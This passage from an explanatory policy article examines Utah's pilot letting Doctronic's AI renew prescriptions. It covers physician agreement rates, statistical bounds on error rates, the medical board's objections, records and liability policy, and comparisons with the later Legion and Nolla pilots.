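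Some of the disagreements concerned safety, though apparently none was grave. According to TechTarget, the physicians who disagreed wanted more information, such as a laboratory result confirming that the renewal was appropriate. After about three months, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic's analyses had rated the risk in each disagreement between none and "minor-to-moderate", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. However, these ratings came from the company, and a missing laboratory result could hide a larger risk.

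Physicians currently hold back about one in 11 of the renewals that the AI recommends, at least until they know more. In phase two, the AI would send those renewals to the pharmacy before a physician sees them.

The state also told the medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a sensible standard, because two competent physicians often differ over whether to ask for another test. But the slides give no figures, and agreement between physicians should be measured by having two physicians judge the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation.

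### What 250 or 1,000 clean cases would show

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error would support an upper bound of about 1.2% on the serious error rate, and 1,000 would support a bound of about 0.3%. If the AI later handled 10,000 renewals a year, it could make up to about 120 serious errors a year under the first bound and 30 under the second.

These bounds apply only to the mix of drugs in the test. Under the original count, 250 patients for 192 drugs would average fewer than two per drug, and most would be taking common drugs. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as mental health and cardiovascular drugs. If the state's new medication groups follow these classes, promoting all nine will take 2,250 prescriptions, and a clean record in a class will support a bound of 1.2% for that class. A rarely used drug may still hardly appear in the test of its class.

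The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only a third, about the share that doctors caught in Biro and colleagues' study of AI-drafted messages, 250 clean reviews would support an upper bound of about 3.6% on the rate of serious errors. The agreement does not provide for planting errors to measure how many the physicians notice. Some errors would be hard for any reviewer to catch, because the physicians judge each renewal on the information the AI has gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart condition, its summary could still look sound.

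Harm may also appear weeks after a renewal, when the patient is in an emergency room with no connection to Doctronic. The company must report bad outcomes it learns of, but the agreement doesn't require it to contact patients later and ask. Follow-up would be especially useful in phase two, when nobody checks renewals before they go out.

### Who checks the evidence

The physicians who reviewed the first renewals worked for Doctronic. They have licenses and reputations to protect, but their employer benefits when the AI needs less supervision. The state has started an independent evaluation, but the five-month results did not come from it. An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. These conclusions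 are only partly reassuring, because people who want drugs they should not have may attack such a system.

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division decide together whether to promote the AI. The state told the medical board that neither gains financially from the pilot. However, the office's official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and a failed pilot would reflect badly on its program. A decision to promote the AI would be easier to trust if the independent evaluators had first published their findings and the number of cases they examined.

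### The dispute with physicians

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned about the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to check for side effects, new interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

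The state refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. This answers the call for an immediate suspension well, but it does not cover phases two and three, when the AI will act before a physician does. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the suspension.

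Much of the dispute is about missing medical records. Doctronic has the patient's answers and the Surescripts record, but it may not have recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital discharge notes. The state acknowledged in its May memorandum that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

The memorandum defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they lack. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based only on the dispensing record. Delay can also do harm, since by one estimate about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The memorandum acknowledges that, unlike the AI, a pharmacist meets the customer and may know them.

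The state considered three policies. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or arrange a free video visit, require the company only to recommend these, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose to require only the recommendation, so patients may decline both, but Doctronic must record why. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude many people the pilot is meant to help.

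This compromise is reasonable in phase one but less convincing later. The state justifies it partly by pointing out that a physician reviews every renewal before release, but phase two removes that review. The state also points out that the list leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the same memorandum calls for laboratory results before renewing several drugs on the list, and mentions that such results are relevant to metformin and statins, which are also on it. The state should reconsider the records policy for each group of drugs before promoting that group.

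Doctronic's founders stress that the company started cautiously. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it left out all injectables for safety, including diabetes drugs it hopes to add if the system proves safe. He attributes about 30% of missed medicines to difficulty getting a prescription, and believes the AI can remove one of the obstacles. The state does not yet have solid evidence of such benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

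Relations with the medical board have improved. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and reviews new proposals. Its members can also help evaluate the Doctronic data, although they had no such role when the state chose the first list of drugs and the first phases.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state had found that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice in one clause and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, in another. It proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the second. The office now bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves.

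Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wrote in *Health Affairs* that AI systems that act like clinicians need a licensing system with common standards. Utah is considering something similar, including a supervised "digital residency" for AI. Such a system could replace the terms the state negotiates with each company, but Utah would still have to decide what an AI must demonstrate to complete the residency.

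### Changing the system and taking authority back

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the product first received. This could easily happen in Utah. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said that the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals now that physicians have found some referrals too cautious. That might help patients, but it would lower the threshold for approval, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply. The office must approve changes to the written procedures, but the agreement does not list the software changes that require a new test. Under the stricter rule for a change of model, Doctronic would have to start the affected groups again or show that the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one.

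The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, and if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem. The agreement has no automatic demotion, such as a return to phase one after a serious error or a month of unusually low agreement. Demotion would be fairly easy, because the company already employs physicians who could review renewals before release. As the AI handled more requests, though, Doctronic would need to keep enough physicians available to take the work back.

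### The newer pilots

Utah's next agreements fill some of these gaps. Legion Health may use AI to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots, with Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually work without human review.

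Nolla's pilot gives AI new authority to prescribe drugs that no clinician has previously prescribed for the patient. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients with severe acne.

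| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | A physician reviews the first 250 prescriptions in each drug group | A physician reviews the first 250 requests | Two independent physicians review every prescription in the first stage |
| Pass mark for the next stage | No number in the agreement | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stop |
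| Second stage | Physicians review 1,000 patients' renewals afterward | Physicians review 1,000 requests afterward; more than 99% agreement required | Physicians review cases afterward, every week |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's first results would not have met Legion's pass mark, even after the second physician's review raised agreement to 97%. The comparison is imperfect because Doctronic covers many more kinds of drug, and physicians may differ more often about them. Legion's rule allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.7%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 cases would lower that upper bound to about 1.6%.

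A hard stop is a condition that forces the AI to hand the case to a person. Legion's include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy. Nolla's requirement that the AI miss none is a floor that matters more than the agreement rate, because a missed pregnancy lowers that rate no more than a difference of opinion about a cream. The requirement is a real test only if enough of the patients have hard-stop conditions. If only 15 of several hundred patients had one, and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to 18% of such cases.

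Nolla and Expect Fitness must also report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then immediately loses its independence, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic demotion. August AI follows the general pattern for refills, in which physicians approve everything until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement.

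*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced independent evaluators together with the new pilots, and the office plans to have such evaluators examine future proposals before approval. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Health systems hold patients' full records and may see the patients who return with complications, so they could supply information that Doctronic's tests have lacked.

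The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended in October 2026. The state had said that the agreement would continue only if the office decided to extend it. An extension would be a good time to give Doctronic a numerical pass mark, a floor for missed hard stops and a 24-hour reporting rule, since Utah has already included all three in agreements with other companies.
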